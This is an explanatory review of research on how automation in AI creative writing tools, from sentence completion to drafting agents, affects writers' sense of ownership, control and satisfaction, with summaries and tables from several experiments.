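# Automation and user control in AI creative writing tools: effects on writers' sense of ownership

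## What do automation, control and ownership mean in a writing tool?

AI writing tools help people write by generating text with a language model, a system that has learned from very large amounts of writing how to continue or answer the text it receives. People use these tools for stories, scripts and poems, as well as for emails, essays and reports. The tools differ in automation, the share of the planning, wording and revising that the tool does instead of the writer. Automation ranges from finishing a sentence to producing a whole novel from one instruction. Researchers want to know whether writers still feel in control, are satisfied, and regard the text as their own as automation increases. A writer can answer yes to one of these questions and no to another, so the terms need to be kept distinct.

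### One scene written with four tools

Suppose a writer wants a short scene in which two sisters empty their late father's bicycle shop, and the younger one finds a ledger of debts he never collected.

A sentence-completion tool suggests a few words at a time. In *Who Owns the Text?*, Zhang, Bu and Dhillon (2026) describe one they built for professional writing such as cover letters. The writer clicks a button, and a suggestion of at most one sentence appears in grey at the cursor. Pressing Tab accepts the text up to the next punctuation mark, and the accepted words turn black and stay editable. A writer who dislikes the suggestion can keep typing. This tool is on-demand, while proactive completion tools show suggestions without being asked. The writer decides the plot and the wording comes from both the writer and the tool, but even a short suggestion can change the story. If the writer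 types "She ran her finger down the names and stopped at" and the tool offers "her sister's", the suggestion introduces a family secret that the writer may never have intended.

With a commenting tool, the writer drafts the whole scene alone, then asks for comments. The tool might point out that the older sister stops speaking halfway through, or that the ledger appears too early to surprise readers. The writer decides the plot and wording, when to ask for comments, and whether to act on them. The tool influences the work by drawing the writer's attention to some faults and not others.

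A chatbot that drafts from a prompt works the other way round. The writer types two lines describing the sisters, the shop and the ledger, and the chatbot returns four hundred words. The writer has chosen the premise and when to ask for help. The chatbot has supplied everything the prompt left open, which is most of the scene, including who speaks first, what the sisters are really angry about, how it ends, and all the wording. The writer can then edit the draft or ask for another.

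An agent is a program that carries out a long series of steps towards a goal without waiting for an instruction at each one. If the writer asks for a novel about two sisters who inherit a bicycle shop, the agent outlines it, writes the chapters in turn, rereads them and revises. The ledger scene appears in chapter three because the agent put it in the outline. The agent supplies both the plot and the wording, and its help is continuous, although the writer can step in along the way. A writer who insists on approving the outline and each chapter regains considerable control over the plot.

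Control here means the writer's power to decide what the text says, how it is worded and when the tool acts. It tends to fall as automation rises, but not always. A writer who rejects nineteen chatbot drafts and rewrites half of the twentieth keeps considerable control, even though the tool is highly automated. Autocomplete automates less, but a writer who accepts every suggestion gives up control over much of the wording.

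### Planning, drafting and revising

We can divide writing into planning (deciding what to write), drafting (turning that into sentences) and revising (changing what is there). The division goes back to Linda Flower and John Hayes, who proposed a model of the writer's thinking around 1980 and called drafting "translating" and revising "reviewing". They did not mean that writers finish one activity before starting the next. Thomson (2026), in *the process of writing*, rereads their 1981 paper and finds that it still describes the work well: "Planning happens mid-sentence." For example, the writer of the bicycle-shop scene may intend a reconciliation, then give the older sister a line so bitter that it rules one out, and have to plan the ending again.

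In *Modeling and Remodeling Writing* (2012), Hayes recalls that the early model of writing included a "monitor" because some writers finished planning before they began to write, while others mixed the two. He later stopped treating planning and revising as separate processes, arguing that each involves the whole activity of writing. Producing a written plan requires thinking of ideas, judging them and putting them into words, and revising requires noticing a problem, planning a solution and wording it.

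This makes it harder than it looks to hand a tool "just the drafting". *The AI Ghostwriter Effect* (Draxler, Werner and colleagues, 2023) cites an analysis by Bhat and colleagues, who used a version of Hayes's model to trace how suggestions affect a writer. A suggestion may affect the writer's ideas as well as the sentences and the typing, as the sister's name in the ledger does. Hayes also notes, from studies in which people thought aloud while writing, that writers often produce more language than they put down, because they reject some sentences in their heads. When a tool supplies the sentences, it does some of the inventing, and more of the writer's work becomes judging.

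*Co-Writing with AI, on Human Terms* (Reza, Thomas-Mitchell and colleagues, 2025) uses the Flower and Hayes model to sort 109 papers on AI writing support published between 2018 and 2024. It identifies four broad design strategies (structured guidance, guided exploration, active co-writing and critical feedback) and maps each onto the parts of writing. The commenting tool above belongs under critical feedback. Completion tools and drafting chatbots fit best under active co-writing, although the two leave the writer very different amounts to do.

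### Where the feeling of ownership comes from

Psychological ownership is the feeling that something is "mine", regardless of who legally owns it. The idea comes from workplace research. Pierce, Kostova and Dirks, in *The State of Psychological Ownership* (2003), trace the feeling to three motives: to be effective in the world, to have an identity, and to have a place of one's own. People can also feel ownership of intangible things. In *Towards a Theory of Psychological Ownership in Organizations*, Pierce, Dirks and Kostova mention young children who believed a nursery rhyme was theirs because they had heard it first, and that nobody else could sing it without permission.

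The same working paper describes three ways the feeling of ownership arises. The first is control. The more a person can use and shape a thing, the more it seems part of that person, so Pierce and his co-authors predict stronger feelings of ownership where employees have autonomy and a voice in decisions, and weaker ones in centralised bureaucracies. The second is intimate knowledge. They borrow an example from the philosopher Simone Weil, of a gardener who has worked a garden so long that it feels like his, regardless of who legally owns it. The third is investing time, ideas, skill and energy in the thing. They give the most weight to creating something from nothing, though people can also invest themselves in something they did not create.

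Applied to the four tools, the theory predicts that ownership depends on how much writers control the text, how well they know it and how much of themselves they invest in it, not just on how much is automated. A writer who drafts alone and asks for comments can develop ownership in all three ways. A writer who accepts a chatbot's first draft has exercised a little control through the prompt, spent a few minutes on it, and may barely know the text. But a writer who spends months cutting and rearranging a novel generated by an agent could come to know it closely, and will have put a great deal into it. According to the theory, that writer should feel real ownership of the novel even though software produced its sentences.

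*Where Do I 'Add the Egg'?* (2025) applies the routes to creative writers working with AI. It describes an effort-based form of ownership, which matches the investment route, alongside a conceptual form, tied to the ideas, and a stylistic one. It links effort to the "IKEA effect", the finding that people value things more when they have worked on them.

The working paper offers propositions for others to test, based largely on research about possessions, homes and child development. A recent experiment outside writing shows how hard such ideas can be to test. In *Vibe Interventions*, Ahmed, Alomar and colleagues (2026) gave 300 people small apps for changing a habit, such as walking more. A language model generated most of the apps. It personalised some of them using a list of the participant's interests, and some participants could ask for changes. People with a personalised app reported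 more ownership than people with a plain generated one, while the chance to ask for changes made no detectable difference. Those who asked for more changes reported less ownership, but this is weak evidence that making changes reduces ownership, since people who dislike their app have more reason to keep changing it. Ahmed and colleagues link personalisation to the intimate-knowledge route, but the fit is loose, because that route involves a person knowing the thing they own, as a gardener knows a garden, whereas in this experiment the model had information about the user.

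### What ownership is not

Perceived control is how much control writers think they had, which can differ from how much they actually had. In the theory, it is one source of ownership, and the two often rise and fall together, but they are judgements about different things. Reza and colleagues distinguish them by tying agency to the writing process and ownership to the finished text. *Shaping AI's Beliefs Before It Generates* (2026), which is about creative AI generally, uses a questionnaire with separate ratings of sense of control and sense of authorship for each of the creator's idea, style, process and final outcome. A novelist could therefore report full control over the idea and hardly any over the style.

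Satisfaction is how content the writer is with the text or the experience of writing it. People can be satisfied with something without feeling that it is theirs. For *A Paradigm for Creative Ownership* (2025), Polimetla, Gero and Glassman interviewed 21 creative professionals about work they did and did not feel they owned. A nonfiction writer told them that pride had little to do with ownership, at least directly. A musician described feeling a "creative attachment" to a piece but no ownership of it.

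Declared authorship is who the writer names as the author when publishing or submitting a text. Draxler and colleagues measured it separately from the sense of ownership because people may sign a text that does not feel like theirs. Copyright is a legal question, and the answer varies by country.

### Putting a number on it

The simplest measure of ownership is a single rating. Polimetla and colleagues asked their interviewees to rate their overall feelings of ownership from 1 to 10, and Zhang and colleagues report ownership on a seven-point scale. A single rating is quick and lets writers decide what "mine" means, but one writer may have the plot in mind and another the prose. More precise wording has problems too. Polimetla and colleagues note that Liang and Gero used the statement "I feel like this writing was purely produced by me". A writer who took one phrase from a chatbot could truthfully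 disagree because of the word "purely" and still feel that the text was theirs.

Another method is to ask participants whom the text belongs to and have them answer on a scale from "me" to "AI". This suits comparisons between tools, because every participant weighs the same two parties. It also assumes that the writer loses whatever ownership the AI gains. A writer who feels the text belongs fully to both and one who feels it belongs to nobody must both choose the middle of the scale.

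Researchers can also ask several questions and average the answers, which reduces the effect of any one question's wording. According to Polimetla and colleagues, Joshi and Vogel asked about personal ownership, responsibility, personal connection and emotional attachment, which closely follow the psychological theory. But the musician with the "creative attachment" would score high on emotional attachment and low on personal ownership, and an average of the two would describe neither feeling.

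### Nine ratings instead of one

Polimetla and colleagues think measuring ownership as a single number is a problem. They looked at ten earlier papers and found that "ownership" meant the concept of a work in one, its style in another, and independence from helpers in a third. They propose that studies instead report a profile of nine dimensions in three groups. The person group covers how the work relates to the self, the process group covers how the creator made it, and the system group covers the creator's place among the people and tools involved.

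The table shows invented scores out of ten on the nine dimensions for two writers of the bicycle-shop story. One, the planner, worked out every turn of the plot and had a chatbot write the prose. The other, the stylist, took the outline from an agent and wrote every sentence by hand.

| Group | Dimension | What the creator rates | Planner | Stylist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Embodiment | How far the work expresses their values and identity | 6 | 6 |
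| Person | Occupancy | How much the work is on their mind | 7 | 4 |
| Person | Recognition | How much credit they get from others | 3 | 3 |
| Process | Control | Their say in the creative decisions | 5 | 5 |
| Process | Intentionality | How deliberate those decisions were | 8 | 5 |
| Process | Effort | Physical and mental work put in | 3 | 8 |
| System | Production | How closely they handled the material itself | 1 | 9 |
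| System | Abstraction | How closely they worked on the concept | 9 | 2 |
| System | Interdependence | How independently they worked (high means more independent) | 3 | 3 |
| | Total | | 45 | 45 |

The planner would gain from a tool that left more of the sentences for them to write, and the stylist from a say in the outline. An experimenter who looked only at the totals would miss this difference and conclude that the two ways of working preserve ownership equally. Polimetla and colleagues give examples outside AI that resemble each case. The planner is like a patron who commissions a painting, and the stylist is like someone filling in a paint-by-numbers kit. An earlier version of the paper, also titled *A Paradigm for Creative Ownership* (Polimetla and Gero, 2025), applies the same reasoning to an artist who makes a picture with generative AI. Production falls, and recognition may fall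 too if onlookers credit the software, but embodiment or even effort can stay high.

The interviews give the scheme some support. Each participant rated one project that felt strongly theirs and one that did not, and ratings on all nine dimensions were higher for the first. Scores for the low-ownership projects also varied far more, which suggests that people lose the sense of ownership in different ways. One novelist, for instance, felt less ownership of a co-written book because the other author had already started it and done the background work. This loss came at the planning stage, where the human co-author had the role that an agent has for the stylist.

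This evidence is still thin. The participants chose the projects themselves, knowing that one should feel like theirs and the other should not, so the scores were almost certain to differ. They worked in fields as different as ceramics and web development, and very few were prose writers. Several said effort made little difference to their sense of ownership, which is hard to reconcile with the investment route. The table also adds up the nine scores, which treats every dimension as equally important, whereas Polimetla and colleagues say the order of importance depends on the context.

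The most consequential choice is to count control as part of ownership. Pierce and colleagues instead treat control as a cause of feeling ownership. If a researcher gives writers more control and then measures ownership with a score that includes a question about control, the score will go up even if the writers feel no differently about the text. Polimetla and colleagues acknowledge that the boundary between control and ownership is open to debate. It is safer to ask about the two separately when testing whether control produces ownership.

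## How much ownership is lost as the tool writes more, and what is gained?

Researchers study how automation affects ownership by giving people a writing task with tools that contribute different amounts, then comparing how they rate the results. Few of these experiments use fiction, and the older ones used language models far weaker than those writers have now. Across these experiments, people feel less ownership when the tool supplies more of the text, but the size of the loss and what they gain in return vary a good deal.

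### Picking phrases or deleting them

In *Suggestion Lists vs. Continuous Generation*, Lehmann, Markert and colleagues (2022) built two writing tools for phones around GPT-2, a model from 2019. One showed three phrases of eight to twelve words below the text, and the writer could tap a phrase to add it, ask for new ones or keep typing. The other continued the writer's opening automatically, adding one word per second. The writer could stop it at any point, edit the text and restart it. Eighteen people aged 18 to 33 used both tools and an ordinary keyboard to write a birthday email and a short story about a holiday. After each text, they rated statements on a five-point scale, including one about feeling like the author, which is close to psychological ownership.

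| | Keyboard only | Picked phrases | Automatic text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling of authorship (median) | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Satisfaction with the text (median) | 4.5 | 4 | 3 |
| Average length in characters | 260 | 340 | 338 |
| Keystrokes | 325 | 171 | 341 |
| Backspaces among them | 46 | 40 | 188 |
| Seconds taken, without waiting for the model | 146 | 189 | 212 |

The differences in authorship and satisfaction were statistically significant between every pair of methods. People pressed half as many keys with picked phrases as with automatic text, yet felt more like the author. Without backspaces, the amount of typing was similar, at about 131 keystrokes per text with picked phrases and 153 with automatic text, and the texts were nearly equal in length. The proportion of AI wording was therefore probably similar too, but this is a rough estimate because people may have deleted some of their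 own words.

The tools differed much more in control. A suggested phrase entered the text only if the writer chose it, whereas automatic text was inserted first and the writer had to delete anything unwanted. Twelve of the eighteen participants complained that they lacked control over the automatic text. Lehmann and colleagues conclude that the kind of action matters, not just the number, and that people who spend their time correcting text feel less like authors than people who spend it choosing and typing.

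The experiment was small, however, and the automatic tool differed from the suggestion list in several ways. It offered one continuation instead of three, acted before the writer had agreed, and made writers delete a lot. GPT-2 also wrote badly. One screenshot shows the suggestion tool offering to continue a locker-room anecdote with "There was a guy with a new shoe in his old sock." A better model would have given people less to delete, and perhaps less reason to feel that they had lost control of the text. Even so, most participants preferred the plain keyboard to either tool. For the birthday email, where they wanted to include personal details, 14 of 18 preferred it, as did 11 of 18 for the holiday story.

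### Sentences or paragraphs

In *Shaping Human-AI Collaboration*, Dhillon, Molaei and colleagues (2024) varied suggestion length while keeping the rest of the tool the same. They recruited 131 people through the health system of an American university, including office staff and some patients. In supervised video sessions in 2023, each person wrote three argumentative texts of at least 250 words: one without AI, one with next-sentence suggestions and one with next-paragraph suggestions, in an order that varied between participants. Participants pressed Tab to get five suggestions from GPT-3, a model from 2020. Sentence suggestions were limited to 30 tokens (words or pieces of words), or about 20 words, and paragraph suggestions to 150 tokens, or about 110 words.

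Without AI, people rated their ownership at about 19 on a scale from 1 to 20. Sentence suggestions lowered the rating by 3.66 points and paragraph suggestions by 5.65. Satisfaction with the finished text started between 13 and 14 and also fell, by 2.14 points with sentence suggestions and 1.89 with paragraph suggestions.

Quality followed a different pattern: paragraph suggestions raised the texts' scores, given by two people out of seven, by 0.18, while sentence suggestions lowered them by 0.29. People also wrote roughly a fifth faster with paragraph suggestions, but no faster with sentence suggestions. Dhillon and colleagues call this a U-shape because the results dip with a little help and recover with more. Their abstract mentions only that sentence suggestions brought no significant improvement, but their results show a statistically significant fall in quality.

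The researchers suspect that interruptions explain the dip. A writer who asks for a sentence has to stop, read five candidates and work out where each would take the argument, all for perhaps twenty words. Asking for a paragraph interrupts the writer about as much but also provides a direction to follow or adapt. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it, and participants rated their workload no differently across the three conditions. It's also possible that GPT-3 wrote better arguments in paragraphs than in isolated sentences. Today's models might remove the dip altogether, so the quality results are probably more out of date than the ownership results.

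Paragraph suggestions improved quality mainly for people who did not write regularly. Their scores rose by 0.53 points, compared with 0.07 for regular writers. Professional writers showed no significant change, and the estimated effect for them was negative, but there were only seven of them, about 5% of the sample. If the result held up in a larger group, professionals would gain only speed in return for the ownership they lose.

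The wording of Dhillon and colleagues' ownership question is a problem because it encourages people to share the credit. They began the question by telling participants that they had collaborated with an AI, then asked how much ownership they felt over "the output of this collaboration". The experiment also controlled only the length of the suggestions. Writers decided how often to press Tab, so two people in the paragraph condition could hand in texts with very different amounts of AI wording.

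The fall in satisfaction is harder to generalise than the fall in ownership. In *Comparing Sentence-Level Suggestions to Message-Level Suggestions in AI-Mediated Communication* (Fu and Jakesch, 2023), 120 people played staff in a legislator's office and answered emails from constituents. People who received whole drafts replied faster and were more satisfied than people who received sentence suggestions, and other readers judged their replies more helpful. The sentence group kept a stronger sense of agency (the feeling of being the one who acts), but took longer because they had to plan each reply and decide when to use a suggestion. Someone answering a stranger's email on behalf of a politician has little personal stake in the wording and good reason to want the job finished. People have a greater stake when they argue for their own opinions, and presumably a greater one still when they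 write a novel.

### What people will pay for a draft

In *The Value, Benefits, and Concerns of Generative AI-Powered Assistance in Writing*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2024) tested stories as well as essays and put a price on the AI's help. They recruited 379 people through Prolific, a website for paid research studies. Each person had to write 200 to 250 words, either an essay on a topic such as taxing junk food or a story around a prompt such as someone saying "Let's go for a walk."

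Participants could write alone for $3 or with ChatGPT for a random sum between $1.50 and $4.50. About half of them could use ChatGPT as an editor, which polished their text and had instructions not to add anything new. The others could use it as the main writer, which produced a full draft from the topic and revised it on request, and the participant put together the final version. Li and colleagues estimated the pay at which half would choose the AI from how many people accepted at each level of pay. For a story drafted by ChatGPT, that was $1.76, so people were willing to give up $1.24, or about 41% of their pay, to have the draft.

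The table shows how people who used ChatGPT differed from those who wrote alone. Ratings are on five-point scales, and an asterisk marks a difference that Li and colleagues report as statistically significant.

| | Essay, AI edits | Essay, AI drafts | Story, AI edits | Story, AI drafts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership | −0.08 | −1.32* | −0.20 | −0.75* |
| Pride | +0.16 | −0.60* | +0.30 | −0.06 |
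| Enjoyment | +0.17 | −0.48* | +0.09 | −0.10 |
| Able to express creative goals | +0.21 | −0.59* | +0.01 | −0.24 |
| Workload | −0.38* | −0.31* | +0.31 | −0.10 |
| Minutes taken | +0.92 | −3.79* | −0.80 | −1.54 |
| Pay given up for the help | $0.17 | $0.45 | $0.06 | $1.24 |

The strongest case for automation is that writers can benefit from it without losing much besides ownership. People who let ChatGPT draft their story felt less ownership of it, but Li and colleagues detected no loss of pride, enjoyment, self-expression, or satisfaction with the process or the finished story. People wanted this help more than any other kind in the experiment and were willing to pay for it. Dhillon and colleagues found that longer suggestions also produced better texts, particularly from inexperienced writers. Someone who has a story to tell but dislikes drafting could reasonably accept some loss of ownership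 in return for these benefits. On this view, a designer who withholds full drafts to protect ownership is overriding the writer's own priorities.

That case has some weak points. Participants named their price after watching a two-minute video, before they had used the tool, so the $1.24 measures what they expected from it. Drafts saved nearly four minutes on essays, but Li and colleagues detected no saving in time or workload for stories. Afterwards, people who had used drafts for stories felt more confident than people who had worked alone about writing essays and other texts with the tool, but not about creative writing, which they had just tried. Li and colleagues suggest that direct experience had corrected their expectations.

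The amount people would give up for a drafted story also depended on their confidence in their creative writing. Confident writers would give up $1.01, compared with $1.36 for the less confident, and the confident writers would have wanted an extra 36 cents to accept ChatGPT as an editor. All the participants were writing a short text for money on an assigned subject, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that people who write to express themselves might value a draft much less. The drafted stories were also more alike than the stories people wrote alone, a drawback that no single writer could have noticed.

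The ownership figures also need caution because people chose whether to use the AI. Someone who dislikes writing stories is more likely to accept a draft, and might have felt little ownership of a story written alone, which would make the AI look worse than it is. But someone who cares a lot about ownership would probably have turned the draft down, so the comparison leaves out some of the people who would have lost the most. Li and colleagues adjusted for age, education, writing confidence and familiarity with ChatGPT, but not for how much people cared about the story.

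Low ownership could also have effects that don't show up in a one-off task. *Optimized but Unowned* (2026), a study of personal goals rather than creative writing, reports that people felt less ownership of goals a language model had written for them, and that those who felt more ownership were more likely to act on their goals. Feeling less ownership of a novel might make it harder for a writer to keep returning to the manuscript for months, a commitment that a 250-word story doesn't require.

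### Writing first or editing a draft

Zwingmann, Pflanzer and colleagues (2026), in *Between the Spark and the System*, avoided self-selection by randomly assigning 400 people in the United Kingdom to a tool. Participants played a journalist and wrote a short article with GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024. In the "augmentation" version, they wrote about 100 words themselves and could then have the AI revise them. If someone typed only bullet points, the chatbot asked for a proper draft in their own words. In the "automation" version, participants entered a title, some keywords and a length, and the chatbot wrote a draft for them to edit.

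Ownership averaged 5.45 out of 7 with augmentation and 3.97 with automation, a large difference that is about the size of the typical spread of ratings between people. Zwingmann and colleagues also measured role identity, or how much participants felt like journalists while they worked, which averaged 5.14 with augmentation and 4.37 with automation. Their analysis suggests that the tool affected role identity through ownership, because they found no separate effect of the tool once they took ownership into account.

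The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the difference. People answered the questions about ownership and identity in the same questionnaire, and the two sets of questions overlap. People rated whether they felt proud of the article as part of ownership, and whether they felt proud to take on the role of a journalist as part of identity. For ownership, they also rated whether the article felt like "a product of my own efforts", which is close to reporting which tool they had used.

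Zwingmann and colleagues expected automation to reduce ownership more when the work meant more to people. They assigned half of the participants an article about pineapple on pizza and the other half one about the teacher shortage. Participants rated the teaching article as more meaningful (5.11 versus 4.61), but automation affected ownership about equally for both topics. The study does not show whether automation makes writing feel less meaningful, because the researchers varied meaning through the topic and did not compare it between tools. The half-point difference between the two topics is also much smaller than the difference between an assigned article and a novel somebody has wanted to write for years.

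The experiment had no group without AI, so it cannot show whether augmentation reduces ownership. It also changed the order of work along with the amount the AI wrote, since the person writes first with augmentation and the AI writes first with automation. Order may itself affect ownership. In interviews for *PeerPen* (2026), a study of a tool that helps volunteers write supportive replies to people with mental health problems, one participant described the work as an even split with the AI and felt most ownership when writing first and using the tool to strengthen the reply. Another felt they were "editing a lot of the work done by the AI" and wanted to do it the other way round. *PeerPen* concludes that order matters more than proportion, though a few interviews can only suggest this. The stage of writing the tool helps with may also matter, but testing this would require experiments that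 compare planning, drafting and revising directly.

### When people feel they own a text the AI drafted

*AI Personalization Paradox* (2026) also found that ownership was lower when people relied more on AI. Two groups wrote with an AI, and one group's AI drew on passages they had highlighted while reading. That group relied on the AI more, edited less actively and reported less ownership (3.72 out of 7, compared with 4.80), but satisfaction did not differ significantly between the groups. The personalisation might have affected ownership in some other way, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the amount of AI text. Still, it adds to the evidence that people can lose ownership without becoming less satisfied.

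Recent studies, however, suggest that people who start from an AI draft can still feel they own the text. In *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026), many participants took their structure or first draft from the AI, made small edits, and still reported ownership and satisfaction. They saw the AI as a tool and themselves as the person who refined the text and gave it a voice. Others rejected AI entirely, including a novelist who wrote, "I severely object to using AI in creative writing." In *From AI dependence to reflective collaboration*, students also kept a sense of ownership when they set the goals, judged what the AI produced and revised it in their own voice, but felt less ownership when they handed the work over to the AI.

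These accounts conflict with the experiments less than they might seem to. In Zwingmann and colleagues' experiment, average ownership under automation was close to the middle of the scale, and ratings varied more than under augmentation. Many people evidently felt that an article drafted by the AI was partly theirs. A participant can sincerely report ownership of an edited draft and might still have felt more if they had written it all.

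People may also feel ownership of work because AI made it possible. *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks* (2026) asked people about tasks they had done with AI, which were not mainly creative writing. People said they could definitely have done 42% of the tasks that felt strongly theirs without AI, compared with 63% of the tasks that felt less theirs. We would expect the reverse if ownership depended only on the share of work a person did. Perhaps people use AI to do more than they could alone on projects they already care about, and to do routine work they would never feel much attachment to.

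One respondent to the same survey felt more ownership "because AI failed so horribly". Participants in *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* were almost always dissatisfied with the AI's first drafts, which left them work to do. As models improve, writers have less reason to change a draft and so put less into it, which could reduce their sense of ownership even if nothing else about the tools changed. The experiments by Lehmann, Dhillon, Li, Zwingmann and their respective colleagues each used a single model, so they cannot test this.

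The evidence that fixing bad text creates ownership is mixed. Lehmann's participants did a great deal of fixing but felt less like authors. *CoAuthor* (2022), a large collection of texts that people wrote with GPT-3, shows no meaningful correlation between the amount of editing and ownership. The effect may depend on what the editing is for. Rejecting a dull ending can help a writer discover the ending they want, while deleting a nonsensical sentence about a shoe in a sock only gets them back to where they were.

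### A sudden drop or a steady fall?

Ownership might drop as soon as AI becomes involved, so that accepting fifty suggestions reduces it little more than accepting one, or it might fall steadily with each suggestion, in which case a tool that writes a little less would preserve a little more of it. The table shows the loss of ownership in each experiment that included people writing alone, as a percentage of the full length of the rating scale. These percentages are only a rough guide because the experiments asked different questions and Lehmann and colleagues report medians for authorship.

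| Experiment | Text | What the AI did | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lehmann and colleagues | Email and short story | Offered phrases to pick | 25% |
| | | Inserted text automatically | 50% |
| Dhillon and colleagues | Essay | Suggested sentences | 19% |
| | | Suggested paragraphs | 30% |
| Li and colleagues | Essay | Edited | 2% (not significant) |
| | | Drafted | 33% |
| Li and colleagues | Story | Edited | 5% (not significant) |
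| | | Drafted | 19% |

The mere presence of an AI does not seem to cause a large drop in ownership. Li and colleagues found no significant loss when ChatGPT edited people's essays and stories. Their estimate for stories is imprecise enough to allow a loss of about half a point out of five, but any loss from editing was smaller than the loss from drafting. *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (2026) offers similar evidence. One chatbot it tested made people develop the substance of an answer themselves instead of giving them finished prose, and ownership rose more with that chatbot than with most of the other designs.

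Writers begin to lose ownership when the tool supplies new wording, and the first few suggestions appear to reduce it the most. In Dhillon and colleagues' experiment, ownership fell by 19% of the scale with sentence suggestions, nearly two-thirds of the 30% fall with paragraph suggestions. These falls roughly tracked how much work the tool took over. People made about 14% fewer changes to the text (additions, deletions and alterations) with sentence suggestions than without AI, and about 32% fewer with paragraph suggestions. Ownership fell slightly more than work did when sentence suggestions were introduced, and slightly less between sentence and paragraph suggestions. This suggests a modest initial drop followed by a gradual decline, but two points are too few to establish the pattern with any confidence.

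*CoAuthor* offers better evidence that ownership falls gradually as the tool writes more. It contains 830 stories and 615 argumentative essays, and people wrote 72.6% of the text on average, according to *Causal Inference for Human-Language Model Collaboration* (2024). People felt more ownership when they had written more of the text, with a correlation of 0.3 for both stories and essays. For satisfaction, the correlations were 0.1 for stories and 0.0 for essays. The correlation with ownership is modest, since a person's share of the text accounts for only about 9% of the variation. People also chose how much AI text to accept, and someone who cares about a story may both write more of it and feel more ownership. Everyone had access to suggestions, so the collection cannot show how ownership changes when AI is first introduced.

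*Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership* (2025) recounts that later experiments by Joshi and Vogel supported the effect of the ratio of human to AI text on ownership. That work led to the question of whether longer prompts can restore some of the lost ownership. The postcard experiments by Draxler and colleagues also found more ownership where people had more influence over the text. Many writers seem to think of ownership this way too. When *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* asked participants to define it, 17 said that it grows with the human share of the work.

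Some of the initial drop may come from the rating scales. People who write alone rate their ownership at or near the top of the scale because there is nobody else to credit. Once they have accepted a single phrase from someone or something else, they have to judge how much of the text is theirs, and an honest writer may take off a point without feeling any less attached to the story. An experimenter could check this by setting the AI's share at several levels, from a few words to most of the text, and giving another group the same phrases from a human editor. If ownership dropped just as sharply with the human editor's first phrase, the cause would be sharing the work at all rather than using AI.

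## Does it matter at which stage of the writing the tool helps?

Most experiments on automation vary how much wording the tool supplies. A tool can also help with the plan and leave the sentences to the writer, or suggest changes to the writer's draft. *From Planning to Revision* (Gero, Long and colleagues, 2026) compared these kinds of help by having 253 people write short essays. One group had no AI, and the other three each had it for only one stage (planning, drafting or revising).

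All participants wrote an outline and had the chance to revise. In the drafting group, the AI turned each participant's outline into a full essay. Afterwards, participants rated how far they agreed that the essay was "truly mine", and estimated how much of its text and how many of its ideas had come from the AI.

Help at any stage lowered writers' sense of ownership, but planning help lowered it only slightly and drafting help the most. Gero and colleagues report this pattern themselves in *From Planning to Revision*. The figures in the table are less certain because they come from a machine-written summary of the paper. The summary gives a single range of credit for the planning and revising groups combined.

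| Stage at which the AI helped | Ownership | Ideas credited to the AI | Text credited to the AI | Essay quality (out of 9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Highest | 2–4% | 2–4% | 5.69 |
| Planning | Slightly lower | 11–16% | 10–24% | 5.85 |
| Revising | In between | 11–16% | 10–24% | 5.79 |
| Drafting | Lowest (a fall of 1.65 points) | 27% | 57% | 7.27 |

The percentages are people's own estimates, and they are rough, since even people who had no AI credited it with 2–4% of their essays. People in the drafting group credited the AI with only 57% of the text, although it had written them a complete draft. They may have rewritten a lot of it, or counted sentences as partly their own because the outline was theirs.

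The AI also improved the essays substantially only when it helped with drafting, which raised the average score by 1.58 points, compared with 0.16 for planning and 0.10 for revising. On these scores, a writer who protects ownership by using the AI only for planning gives up nearly all of the improvement. The scoring scheme came from IELTS, an English-language examination, so it rewards fluent and well-organised prose, which language models produce easily. A scheme that gave more weight to original argument might show a smaller gain from drafting help.

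According to the summary, people often ignored the AI's planning suggestions or found them redundant. Suggestions that people don't use can't do much to reduce their sense of ownership or improve the essay, so this finding doesn't show that planning is a safe stage at which to use AI. *Lessons from Real-World Deployment of a Cognition-Preserving Writing Tool* (2026) describes something similar in a classroom, where students used AI suggestions before drafting to test their own ideas and look for other angles, rather than as content to adopt.

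Planning help can replace much of the writer's thinking. *Co-Writing with AI* (2026), a study of students' academic writing, classes asking the AI for an outline to start drafting from as shallow engagement, and using it to reorder points as deep engagement. A student who takes the whole outline from the AI has handed over most of the planning. Gero and colleagues found that ownership fell as the AI contributed more text and ideas, so the stage may matter mainly because it affects how much the AI contributes. A study could test this by giving some people a complete AI outline and having them write every sentence themselves. If they felt much less ownership than people who had received only suggestions, limiting the AI to planning would not be enough to protect ownership.

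### Why the AI added ideas to people's own outlines

The group that used AI for drafting had planned their essays without it, yet they credited it with significantly more of the ideas than the group that used it for planning did. This may be because an outline, though meant to contain the ideas, leaves a lot undecided.

Suppose someone plans an essay arguing that a town should close its high street to cars. The outline has three points: the air would be cleaner, the street would be safer, and shopkeepers will object. An AI that turns this into an essay has to decide what the shopkeepers are afraid of and how to answer them. It might write that people on foot spend less per visit but come back more often, which wasn't in the outline and could easily be the best point in the essay.

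With planning help, the AI might suggest the same point as an item on a list. The writer would have to notice it, decide to use it and work out how to express it. In a finished draft, the point is already part of a fluent paragraph and stays unless the writer removes it. Writers were in the same position with Lehmann and colleagues' automatic text, but with a finished draft they have to check the ideas as well as the wording. Hayes's account of writing would predict this, since turning a plan into sentences involves inventing some of the content.

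The other possible explanation is that people misjudged where the ideas came from. The summary reports that participants found it hard to separate ideas from text when the AI had written fluent prose. One said, "The ideas were mine, but what resulted was not." People may not fully recognise their own ideas in the AI's wording, and may credit the AI with them.

Both explanations are probably partly true, but they have different remedies. If the AI adds ideas, writers could limit the loss of ownership by planning in more detail or by deleting every claim that was not in the outline. If unfamiliar wording makes writers' own ideas feel foreign, neither step would help much, and writers would have to rewrite the sentences. Independent readers could help settle which explanation matters more by comparing each finished essay with its outline and marking the ideas that appear only in the essay.

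### Does the pattern hold for stories?

Gero and colleagues tested only essays. Li and colleagues compared AI drafting with AI editing for both essays and stories, which partly tests whether the essay findings apply to stories. Writers felt less ownership with drafting than with editing in both, but the gap was less than half as large for stories (0.55 points on a five-point scale, compared with 1.24 for essays).

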